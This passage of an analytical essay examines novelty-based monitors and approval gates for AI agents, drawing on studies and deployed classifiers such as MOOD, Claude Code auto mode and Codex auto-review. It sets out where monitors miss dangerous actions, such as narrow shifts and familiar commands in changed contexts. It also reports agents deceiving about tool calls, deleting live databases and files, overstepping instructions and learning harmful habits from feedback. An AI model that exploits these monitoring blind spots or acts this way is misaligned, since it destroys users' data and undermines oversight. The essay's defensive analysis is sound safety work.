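The published average includes the familiar kinds. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both scores. Adding both scores raised the published average by 5 to 8 points for five of the six models tested, but by only 0.4 points for Gemma 2 27B, which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings. With both scores, the smallest monitor (1.5 billion parameters) slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model from the same family.

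The tool and code rows matter most for agents, and recall in them is very low. Raising alarms at random on 1% of conversations would give a recall of 1%, so the monitor with both scores was no better than chance on missing tools and insecure code. Mahalanobis distance did best on hidden tool calls, at 8.5%, but adding perplexity cut that to 2.2%.

Adding the scores also lets a guard model's confidence that a conversation is safe outweigh a large distance. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 100 totals 6 and triggers an alarm. If the guard model is more confident and gives a score of −8, the total is 2 and the conversation passes. Feng and colleagues describe a guard model that has seen only successful, harmless tool calls and wrongly learns that all tool calls are safe. Such false confidence could outweigh the distance.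 ThriftyDAgger avoids this problem because it requests help when either score is high, but each threshold then has to be higher to keep the same number of alarms.

### Which failures each score catches

Feng and colleagues explain the perplexity results by looking at individual tokens. Flattery runs through a sycophantic answer, so many of its tokens are surprising. A false report about a tool call may contain only a few surprising tokens, and averaging over the conversation dilutes them. For example, if 100 of 400 tokens each add 1 to the negative log probability, the average rises by 0.25. If only 10 tokens each add 5, it rises by 0.125, even though each of those tokens is much more surprising.

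In the tests of Mahalanobis distance, a two-dimensional plot of activations from the largest Qwen guard model tested showed familiar conversations mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell near the same line, so distance added little to what the guard model already detected. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from it, and distance improved their detection the most in relative terms. These relative gains make the method look better than it was, since recall on insecure code rose from zero to only 3.2%.

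Mahalanobis distance raised the average by 6 points when it used the guard model's activations at the last token, but by only 0.5 to 1.2 points when it used activations from the original Gemma model, before any safety training. Distance was therefore useful in an encoding already shaped by labelled examples of harm. This fits the earlier finding that embeddings may contain a safety signal that distance alone doesn't detect.

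Training on more labelled failures helped more than the novelty scores did. When Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven unfamiliar sets and tested it on the one left out, recall averaged about 52%, by my calculation from their figures. The gains were largest for scheming and the two kinds of tool deception, while recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%. Some of the improvement came from similarities between sets, such as the two on tool deception, so the model might improve less on a completely new kind of failure.

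Another test used an ensemble, the approach that worked for ThriftyDAgger's robots. Taking the highest score from five guard models lowered average recall to 37.1%, because the models gave nearly the same answers.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD includes the control that T3's multilingual tests lacked, a set of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations wrongly flagged |
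|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples added | 7.6% |

The 1% false positive rate holds only for familiar safe conversations. If 2% of a service's harmless traffic resembled the Swahili set, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 2.9% of all harmless conversations.

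Twenty examples repaired most of the damage, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove harmless novelties once they have checked them. But someone still has to notice each new kind and confirm that it is safe, and 7.6% is well above the 1% target. Making Swahili familiar could also make harmful conversations in that language harder to catch. The unchanged recall doesn't rule this out, because none of the seven unsafe sets tests such conversations.

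Another method caused far fewer false alarms. Feng and colleagues asked a separate instruction-following model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and added its answer to the guard score. This raised average recall to 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But the method was less reliable across models, and it slightly lowered recall for the smallest Qwen monitor.

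### Where the two studies agree

Comparing the unfamiliar texts used in each paper shows that the two sets of results are compatible. T3's best scores came from texts that differed from its safe prompts in many ways, such as source, genre or language. MOOD's Swahili test shows that a change on that scale can raise a novelty score even when there is no danger. T3's weaker results on direct requests, and its failure on HH-RLHF, resemble MOOD's tool and code failures, where dangerous conversations have much the same form as safe ones.

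The worked example with normal coordinates showed the same difference between broad and narrow shifts. A coded jailbreak is a broad shift because it changes nearly every word of the request. The shift is narrow when an assistant says a playlist is ready after an error kept it from being created, since that one sentence is false and the rest of the conversation is routine. A monitor needs to compare that sentence with the error message, and a general measure of unfamiliarity may give the mismatch almost no weight.

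Together, the studies support using a novelty score alongside a guard model, with people available to review harmless novelties and add them to the reference set. They don't support relying on the score alone to decide whether an agent may act. T3 could be tested on MOOD's data one conversation at a time, with the harmless Swahili set included. That would show how much of its performance comes from detecting harm rather than a change of source, and how much depends on seeing many harmful texts together.

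## Applying a novelty gate to an agent that acts over many steps

The tests of T3 and MOOD scored single prompts or conversations. An agent reaches a new situation at every step, so the gate's designer also has to choose which part of the situation to compare, whose experience to compare it with, and how many alarms to accept over a long run.

### What to compare

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix failing date tests and push the fix to a shared server. The reference set is the log of 500 earlier tasks in the same repository. In many of them the agent force-pushed its own branches, replacing the server's copy with its local one. This time a colleague added work to the branch an hour ago, and a force-push would remove that work.

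The table shows how each step would probably look to a gate.

| Step | Latest message received | Proposed action | Whole history | One-line summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | New (the request) | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| 2. Open the date code | New (an unusual error) | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| 3. Edit the code | Familiar (a known file) | New (a new edit) | New | Familiar |
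| 4. Run the tests again | Familiar (file saved) | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| 5. Push the fix | Familiar (tests passed) | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| 6. Force-push | Familiar (push rejected) | Familiar | New | Familiar |

Only step 6 is dangerous. A gate that compares the latest message with past experience stops the agent at steps 1 and 2, and one that compares the action stops it at step 3. A gate that compares whole histories stops the agent at step 6, but also at every other step. A gate that compares summaries never stops it.

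Whole histories almost never repeat. With just ten distinguishable options per step, the agent would have a million possible histories after six steps and $10^{20}$ after twenty, but the log holds 500 runs. Real histories also contain timestamps, file contents and error messages that rarely recur exactly.

An embedding of the history can have the opposite problem. If it averages over 50,000 tokens, a 20-token command makes up 0.04% of the average, so two runs that differ only in their last command have almost identical embeddings. Small differences can still decide how a run ends. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed an action or a tool response in recorded runs and let the agents continue from there. When the original run had failed, 85.7% of the new continuations succeeded, though some might have succeeded on a rerun without the change. Embeddings of the original and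 edited histories overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional plot.

A summary makes runs comparable by leaving out details. The summary "pushing a finished fix" describes both step 6 and thousands of harmless steps. "Overwriting a colleague's work" would be new to the log, but a program can write that summary only if it checks who made the last change and treats the answer as important. The same problem affected the nearest-neighbour oracle of Plaut and colleagues in the case of the 3 mm spot.

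Anthropic compared several kinds of input for the classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when its input included the agent's own messages and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic chose to use the user's messages and the tool calls. The classifier assesses risk and authorization, not novelty, but its results show that a longer input can make a monitor worse.

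In the coding example, that choice would keep the server's rejection notice from the classifier, because the notice is a tool result. Claude Code fills some of these gaps with specific checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command could discard uncommitted work, the program first checks for such work itself and adds the result to the classifier's input.

### Whose experience counts

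Step 6 is ordinary relative to a language model's pretraining data. Public tutorials and forum answers often show a force-push after a rejected push, so the command would probably have a low perplexity. Commands for a company's private deployment tool could have a high perplexity even if the agent uses the tool safely every day.

A gate could instead measure distance from safety-training data, as the Mahalanobis score in MOOD did. A force-push would then be familiar only if the trainers had collected similar examples, and a similar example may be labeled "safe" because the agent owned the branch in that example.

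The deployment's own log would include the private tool. But the log starts empty, so at first every action is new and the gate constantly stops the agent. Later, the log may contain mistakes that nobody noticed. If the agent erased a colleague's work with a force-push and nobody traced the loss to it, the log records the force-push as uneventful. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by storing only the mentor's answers.

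Pooling logs from several agents builds up a record of past actions faster, but it can hide which agent is acting. Deleting a database table may be routine for an agent that works for the database team and alarming for one that works for the marketing team, but it counts as familiar for both if their logs are combined.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a gate wrongly stops 1% of safe steps. If these errors are independent, the chance that a safe 100-step run has none is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the gate interrupts about 63% of safe runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would have to wrongly stop only about 0.05% of safe steps.

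Most of the alarms are also false. Let $p$ be the share of steps that are dangerous, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1 - p) f} .$$

Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous and recall is 45%, close to the average for MOOD's best monitor. Over 10,000 steps, the gate raises about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.45 real ones, so about one alarm in 220 is real. Perfect recall would improve this only to one in 101, so the designer gains more by reducing false alarms or by checking only the steps that can do damage.

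The share of runs interrupted can differ considerably from 63% if false alarms are correlated. An unfamiliar file that stays in the context may trigger the gate many times in a row. If false alarms come in streaks of ten, the gate interrupts only about 10% of runs at the same 1% rate. If they all fall in a few unusual runs, such as those of a customer who writes in Swahili, the gate might interrupt 1% of runs at every step, which makes the agent useless to that customer. The share can also rise to 100% if every run contains exactly one harmless oddity that triggers the gate, such as a new error message.

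In each case the average is still one false alarm per 100 safe steps, so one alarm in 220 is still real. If false alarms came in streaks of ten and a person could dismiss each streak at once, about one decision in 23 would concern a real danger.

A gate that sends steps to a person for approval also depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if a gate flags 45% of dangerous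 steps and a reviewer late in a session rejects 5% of those, only about 2% of dangerous steps are prevented.

### Learning from successful runs

An agent's successful runs are easy to collect, and a detector can use them as its reference set. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a detector called OAT on about 100 successful runs, with no failures and no labels on individual steps. OAT is designed to identify which steps caused a run to fail.

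OAT represents each step by a language model's internal vector for the action, computed with all the earlier history in the context. This is a compromise between comparing bare actions and comparing whole histories. OAT reduces the vector to 64 numbers and draws a smooth curve through the sequence of steps. A small network learns how such curves move in successful runs and reconstructs each step from that pattern. The score is the squared reconstruction error,

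$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_t$ is the actual vector for step $t$ and $\hat{h}_t$ is the reconstruction.

Yeh and colleagues tested OAT on 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark that supplied the training runs, and on 184 failed runs by different agents from the Who&When collection. The AUROC below measures how well OAT separates faulty steps from sound ones. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps that OAT flagged.

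| Method | MCP-Atlas AUROC | MCP-Atlas F1 | Who&When AUROC | Who&When F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.529 | 0.255 | 0.547 | 0.137 |
| GPT-5, asked to find the errors | 0.515 | 0.181 | 0.584 | 0.152 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.589 | 0.411 | not tested | not tested |
| OAT | 0.629 | 0.435 | 0.758 | 0.211 |

OAT beat GPT-5 (2025) and was thousands of times faster. It only slightly outperformed Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector that scores each step separately. On Who&When, fewer than one in five of the steps OAT flagged matched the label, although the labels there mark only the first decisive error.

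One component of OAT makes the detector respond less to changes between steps that look unlike the training runs. Adding this component lowered AUROC by 0.028 on MCP-Atlas but raised it by 0.172 on Who&When, which is outside the detector's reference data.

OAT can't serve as a gate in its present form. It works only on runs already known to have failed, and it fits a curve through the complete run, so it can't score a step until the run is over. Its threshold is also too low for live use, because Yeh and colleagues set it so that about 20% of the steps in successful runs exceed it. If alarms were independent across steps, a gate with that threshold would interrupt 89% of successful ten-step runs.

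OAT's labels also concern task failure, not harm. The faulty steps are invented facts, wrong tool calls and mishandled errors that led to a wrong result. In the coding example, the tests pass and the fix reaches the server, so an outcome check would count the force-push run as a success, and OAT could learn it as part of normal behaviour.

### Predicting trouble during a run

After each step of a run, Dream2Discern reads the history so far and estimates whether the run will end badly. It learns from labelled examples of good and bad runs. For each batch of examples, the training procedure finds a small change to the network's weights that makes its predictions worse, then trains the network to predict correctly despite that change.

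In one coding run, an agent that was supposed to check a colleague's code replaced a correct median function with one that returned the maximum. Dream2Discern predicted failure at that step, two interactions before a test failed.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. A run is bad in AFTraj-2K if the agent fails its task, and in StepShield if the agent violates a policy, which is closer to harm. The table gives the AUROC for telling bad runs from good ones.

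| Score | Task failure | Policy violation |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity) | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Dream2Discern, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Perplexity was nearly useless for both detecting policy violations and predicting task failure. The general-purpose judge detected violations very well but was much worse at predicting failure, and three other commercial models showed the same pattern. A detector that is good at one may therefore be poor at the other.

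Labels account for most of Dream2Discern's success. The same network trained without the weight changes had AUROCs of about 0.94 on both benchmarks.

Dream2Discern raised many false alarms despite its high AUROCs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of bad runs, it flagged 32% of successful runs in AFTraj-2K and 53% of clean runs in StepShield. About half the runs in each test were bad. If only one run in 100 contained a violation, then at the StepShield rates, about one in 56 flagged runs would contain one.

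Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to set thresholds for long runs. Because scores can drift as a history grows, they first convert each score to a percentile among scores at the same step of successful runs. They then take the highest percentile in each successful run and choose a cutoff that about 95% of those maxima stay below. This aims for false alarms in 5% of runs instead of 5% of steps, whether or not the alarms are correlated. They note that their version doesn't guarantee the 5% rate, because it uses the same training runs to compute the percentiles and to choose the cutoff.

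Other detectors check a single action against the user's request. If a user says "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for a date that nobody mentioned, the tool call looks routine, but the date has no source. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained an add-on to a small language model to detect such invented details. For one of the two models they tested, the add-on's AUROC was 0.966 on their own test set and 0.925 on a separate collection of tools. Using the model's uncertainty about its tokens as the detector gave only 0.674 and 0.485, because models often invent details confidently. At a 1% false positive rate, the add-on caught 38.7% of the invented details in their own test set.

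### A robot that can decline a task

In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) built a gate closer to a classic novelty gate, for robot arms whose control network takes camera images and a written instruction. Before the arm moves, the system embeds the images and the instruction and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three clusters fitted mainly to successful attempts. A small network then uses the distance to select whether the robot starts the task, declines it, or pauses while its model describes the scene and adds the description to the instruction. After a pause, the system measures the distance again, and the robot either starts or declines the task.

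Images carried most of the useful information. On a scale where 100 is perfect, distance in the image embeddings scored 84.3 for choosing among the three decisions, compared with 54.8 for the text embeddings and 85.8 for the combined embeddings. Nearest-neighbour distance between images scored 73.9. Izzo and colleagues attribute the poor text result to repetitive instructions. A coding agent's text varies much more, so the result may not apply there, but such an agent often has no camera images to rely on if text distance works poorly.

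In simulation, the robots would have failed in 641 (94%) of the 682 cases in which the system declined. But the published success rates imply that the robots without the system failed about 56% of all attempts, so declining at random would also have looked right more than half the time.

The system also accounted for the robot's ability. On the two hardest kinds of change to a task, it declined 236 of 240 attempts with a weaker control network and 195 of 240 with a stronger one. The tasks were the same, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. The system's small network had learned from each robot's own successes and failures, outcome data that a plain distance threshold lacks.

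These outcomes are again task failures, so a robot that puts the bowl in the right place but breaks a glass on the way counts as successful. The system also decides only once, before the arm moves, so it can't respond if a person then reaches into the workspace.

### When deployed coding agents ask permission

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have described how their coding agents decide when to ask for approval, and none describes measuring distance from past cases. The agents use familiarity in a more limited way, through lists, saved approvals and records of what existed before the session.

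OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can change and their network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven, and in three of those cases Codex stopped to ask the user. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

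Limiting review in this way also raises the share of alarms that are real. If the gate in the earlier calculation checked only those 720 actions, and they included all the dangerous ones, about one alarm in 17 would be real instead of one in 220. Assuming that they include every dangerous action is a strong assumption, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could act harmfully inside the sandbox without any review.

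Within the company, OpenAI (2026) also requires approval when Codex tries to reach "unfamiliar domains". The policy allows expected destinations and blocks some others by name, so whether a domain counts as familiar depends on an administrator's list, not on how often Codex has visited it.

Cursor's agent follows a similar order. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, approved calls run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include an interruption. If blocks were independent and each one interrupted the user, two reviewed actions per chat would be enough to push the interruption rate above 7%. But the agent often finds another route after a block, so many blocks never reach the user.

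Claude Code's auto mode first applies saved rules and allows most read-only actions and edits in the working directory. The classifier reviews nearly everything else. It blocks force-pushing by default, so it should stop step 6 of the coding example no matter how many times the agent has force-pushed before.

Some of Claude Code's rules depend on whether something is new. The classifier treats remote repositories as trusted if they were there when the session started, but not if the agent added them later. The deletion rules reverse the usual logic of a novelty gate by protecting older things. The classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs that it created during the session.

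The nearest equivalent to a stored reference set is the option "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that choosing it for a command saves a text pattern, such as `npm test *`, that applies to later sessions in the same repository. The pattern only roughly captures what the user approved. A broad rule such as `devbox run *` would allow any command placed after `devbox run`, including a forced deletion with `rm -rf`. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on.

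Earlier approvals have misled the classifier too. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. The current rules are stricter. To approve a force-push, the user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that push.

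## Familiar but dangerous, unfamiliar but safe

The force-push in the coding example was familiar but dangerous because a colleague had just added work to the branch. A familiar action can also be dangerous, or an unfamiliar one safe, for several other reasons.

### A routine command in a changed context

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands unsupervised. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. One Prisma command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. Both the command and the address were probably familiar to the agent by then, and the mistake was using them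 together.

Other accidents are similar. Willison (2025) quotes the command with which a coding agent deleted a user's home directory, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. It is a routine clean-up except for the last two characters. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent rebuilding a test environment whose folders contained links to live files elsewhere. The agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes.

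Changes in context can also mislead the agent's own judgement. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) altered one risk factor at a time in 157 recorded agent runs, keeping the task and tools as similar as possible. In one example, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The original tool output shows that the computer is running a video editor, and the altered output shows that it is running an intensive-care monitor.

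Removing any chance to review an action before it took effect made the most difference. Of the 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original, 45 became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had withheld customers' personal data sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. Making an action affect more people or systems turned 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe. Shang and colleagues did not test novelty scores, but edits this small would probably change an embedding of the run very little.

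### Three hundred uneventful uses

A hazard can also be rare within a common situation. Suppose an agent has run a clean-up script 300 times without harm. If each run independently causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of this record is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$ that is about 0.05, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only harm rates above about 1%. In general, $n$ harmless runs rule out rates above roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs.

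Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't reflect even this much. After the first run, an identical run has a distance of zero, and the other 299 runs can't reduce it.

The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. If the script mishandles 29 February, 300 daily runs may never reveal it.

### Harm inside the reference set

An agent can also learn a harmful habit from its own record. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose the kind of action that had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the company. One customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had requested, and a medical agent told a user who had been shot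 to take deep breaths. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe in these cases.

A novelty gate that used the same histories as its reference set would let the unrequested refund through, because the refund closely matches earlier cases. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is still high. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) similarly found in *History Anchors* that most leading models, when told to stay consistent with past actions, continued to act harmfully after a harmful history but acted safely after a safe one.

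### Ordinary steps that add up

Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a project folder to make a chart. Two days later, a user asks it to share that folder with a contractor. Both steps are routine, but together they give the contractor the customer list. *DreamGuard* (2026) calls this long-horizon risk, in which an action looks harmless on its own but contributes to a hazardous outcome.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, generated many such sequences for users with no bad intent. In one pattern, a search returns several matches and the agent picks one without telling the user. In another, a later call uses an outdated value, such as an old account number for a transfer.

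A gate that scores each step separately would probably pass all of these. Scoring whole histories instead would not help much, because they are almost always new. To catch the shared-folder case, the system has to record that the folder now contains personal data.

### How a reference set drifts

Many agents store their own runs and reuse them. If a gate compares new cases with these runs and nobody reviews what is stored, each new case only has to be close to the last one. For example, a gate might allow any refund within \$5 of a stored refund, starting from a single approved refund of \$20. If the agent stores every refund it makes, it can go to \$25, then \$30, and reach \$500 after 96 refunds without triggering an alarm. With a threshold of $\varepsilon$, $n$ such steps can take the agent up to $n\varepsilon$ away from anything a person approved.

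Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would stop this agent at the first refund above \$25, because the algorithm stores only the mentor's answers. García and Fernández's simulated car, however, found its shorter route by extending its memory in small steps, and a designer who freezes the reference set gives up that kind of learning.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of adding runs to an agent's memory. The figures below are success rates for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

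| What the agent stored | Health-record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed initial set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they stored every new case than when they stored none. As the driving agent's memory filled up, its tasks resembled the stored cases more closely, but its success rate stayed low because many of those cases contained errors. A gate based on similarity would have rated the agent as increasingly safe. These were task failures, not harms, but the same mechanism could spread a harmful action.

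Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and this single bad precedent apparently caused the change. Each test had too few requests for the exact timing to mean much.

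Deleting the bad precedent may not undo its effects. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes later runs, and the agent then draws the same lesson from those runs. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this cycle. Their design keeps the raw runs but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It had the highest overall success rate of the memory designs they tested, although the agent can still pick up old errors from the raw runs. This suggests that a novelty gate should record which earlier case made each new one acceptable, so that a reviewer who removes a bad case can also find the cases that depended on it.

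### Harmless novelty

A working agent constantly meets new things that don't matter. A customer has an unusual name, a supplier sends a spreadsheet instead of a PDF, an updated tool renames a field, or a new colleague writes in short fragments. Any of these can raise a novelty score, as harmless Swahili conversations did in MOOD.

Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence that unfamiliar tasks need not cause failures. They sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and presented the groups one at a time, so each change of group brought tasks unlike the recent ones. The agents generally performed about as well as they did with the original order, and one version of the driving agent did better. The groups came from the same data sets, so the new tasks were only fairly mildly unfamiliar.

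Whether a new format is harmless also depends on what the agent does with it. A date written 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March. That hardly matters in a file name, but it does in a payment instruction.

### Knowing the danger and acting anyway

In all these cases, the agent or the gate has to work out what an action will do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested whether language models apply what they know about danger. They collected 934 agent runs in an environment where a language model simulated the tools, then selected 328 distinct runs that contained a risky action. Each run became three tests:

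- **Knowledge.** The model read a short abstract description, such as an agent that deletes files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they are important. It had to say whether this was risky.
- **Identification.** The model read the full run, including the instructions, actions and tool outputs, and answered the same question.
- **Execution.** The model received the run up to the point before the risky action and had to continue it. It passed only if another language model gave its actions the highest safety score.

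Across nine models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, pass rates were above 98% for knowledge, 60% to 88% for identification and 5% to 26% for execution. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller in more capable models.

The design makes these gaps hard to interpret exactly. Every run in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The execution test used situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so its low pass rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Still, the models often took actions they could recognize as dangerous when asked.

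Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate call to the same model to critique each proposed action before the agent took it. Before the verifier checked the action, another call rewrote the run as an abstract description. In one case, the verifier flagged the date range of some financial data when given the full run, but when given the abstract description, it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

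The average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69% across eight models. Tang and colleagues call this a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure is in percentage points. The share of risky actions fell from 86% to 31%, a relative reduction of about 64%. Safety instructions alone raised the pass rate to 45%. Adding the verifier had little effect on helpfulness for most models.

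The agents here did not recognize the consequences of their actions. The models already knew that deleting unchecked files is dangerous, but a novelty score would not have helped them notice that they were about to do it, because clearing a full disk is a familiar request.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Shang and colleagues found that frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases where no safe way to fulfil the request existed, and in 5% to 7% where one did. Across all 20 models tested, the models most often acted unsafely by missing the risk and carrying out the request.

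### Separating reliability from stakes

An agent can be unreliable at something that hardly matters, or very reliable at something where a single error would be a disaster. A standard rule from decision theory uses both facts. If $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$p \, L > c .$$

Suppose asking carries a penalty of 10. The familiar action might be routinely deleting old records from a production database, and the unfamiliar one might be making a chart with a new tool for the first time.

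| Action | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Decision rule | Novelty gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar deletion | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | Ask | Act |
| Novel chart | 20% | 5 | 1 | Act | Ask |

The novelty gate gets both actions wrong, even though it correctly identifies the one on which the agent is less reliable. Under the rule, the agent asks about any action whose chance of error exceeds $c/L$. This threshold is 0.01% for the deletion. For the chart, asking is never worthwhile, because even a guaranteed error would do less harm than asking.

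When a bad deletion would mean a loss of 100,000, a clean record rarely justifies deleting without asking. After 300 deletions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%, so the expected loss per deletion could be as high as 1,000. Lowering the bound on expected loss to 10 would take about 30,000 deletions without a failure.

The simple rule assumes that the person who answers catches every error. If they catch only a fraction $q$, asking is worthwhile when $q\,p\,L > c$. At the 5% catch rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session, asking about the deletion prevents an expected loss of only 5 and itself causes a loss of 10. Asking would still leave an expected loss of 95, and acting without asking isn't safe either, so the designer needs a different safeguard, such as a backup or a more attentive reviewer.

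The loss is hard to estimate in money, but some of the factors that determine it can be checked. Shang and colleagues varied several of these, including the number of people or systems affected, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can reverse the action. Checking these factors doesn't require comparing the action with past cases. ThriftyDAgger also separated novelty from risk, but its risk score left out the size of the loss.

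### Harms that nobody has listed

The best argument for keeping a novelty score is that the decision rule needs an estimate of the loss, and nobody can estimate a loss they haven't thought of. When an action could cause a kind of harm that no rule or training set covers, its unfamiliarity may be the only warning.

Chen and colleagues show that lists of known harms have gaps. They wrote rules that prevented every unsafe case in three agent-safety benchmarks, then had a language model generate new cases for the same tools. With all the rules in place, more than 20% of the new cases were still unsafe. The cases were designed to cause trouble and the agents used small models, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

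But an unlisted harm isn't necessarily unfamiliar. These cases involved the same tools as the benchmarks and plausible requests from ordinary users, so a novelty gate might have let many of them through. Chen and colleagues also chose not to use similarity of meaning to decide whether two failures were the same, because they consider it unreliable.

An invented example shows when a novelty score helps. Suppose one step in 10,000 causes an unlisted harm with a loss of 100,000, and asking before a step incurs a loss of 10. The expected loss from acting is also 10 per step, so without more information the agent has no reason to prefer asking or acting. Now suppose half of the harmful steps are unfamiliar but only 5% of the safe ones are. The expected loss from acting rises to about 100 for an unfamiliar step and falls to about 5 for a familiar one, so the agent should ask only about unfamiliar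 steps, as a novelty gate does. If only 5% of the harmful steps were unfamiliar, the score would carry no information and both expected losses would stay at 10.

The argument therefore holds when unlisted harms are unfamiliar more often than safe steps are. That is plausible when an agent enters a new kind of system or receives a powerful tool that nobody has reviewed, but much less plausible when the harm comes from a familiar tool in a changed context. The encoding must also register the difference, and the reference set must exclude the agent's unchecked experience. The alarm must come before the action, and the person who receives it must be able to recognize a harm they had not predicted.

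Whether an agent should ask before an unfamiliar step also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the worst outcome in the example were a loss of 100 instead of 100,000, the expected loss of an unfamiliar step would be only 0.1, and asking would waste time. A designer can often limit the worst outcome without knowing what might cause it. After the Prisma accident, Antipov recommended separate test databases, read-only access by default and confirmation before any command that changes the database's structure or deletes data. Read-only access would have protected the tables even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might use the live database as a scratch copy.

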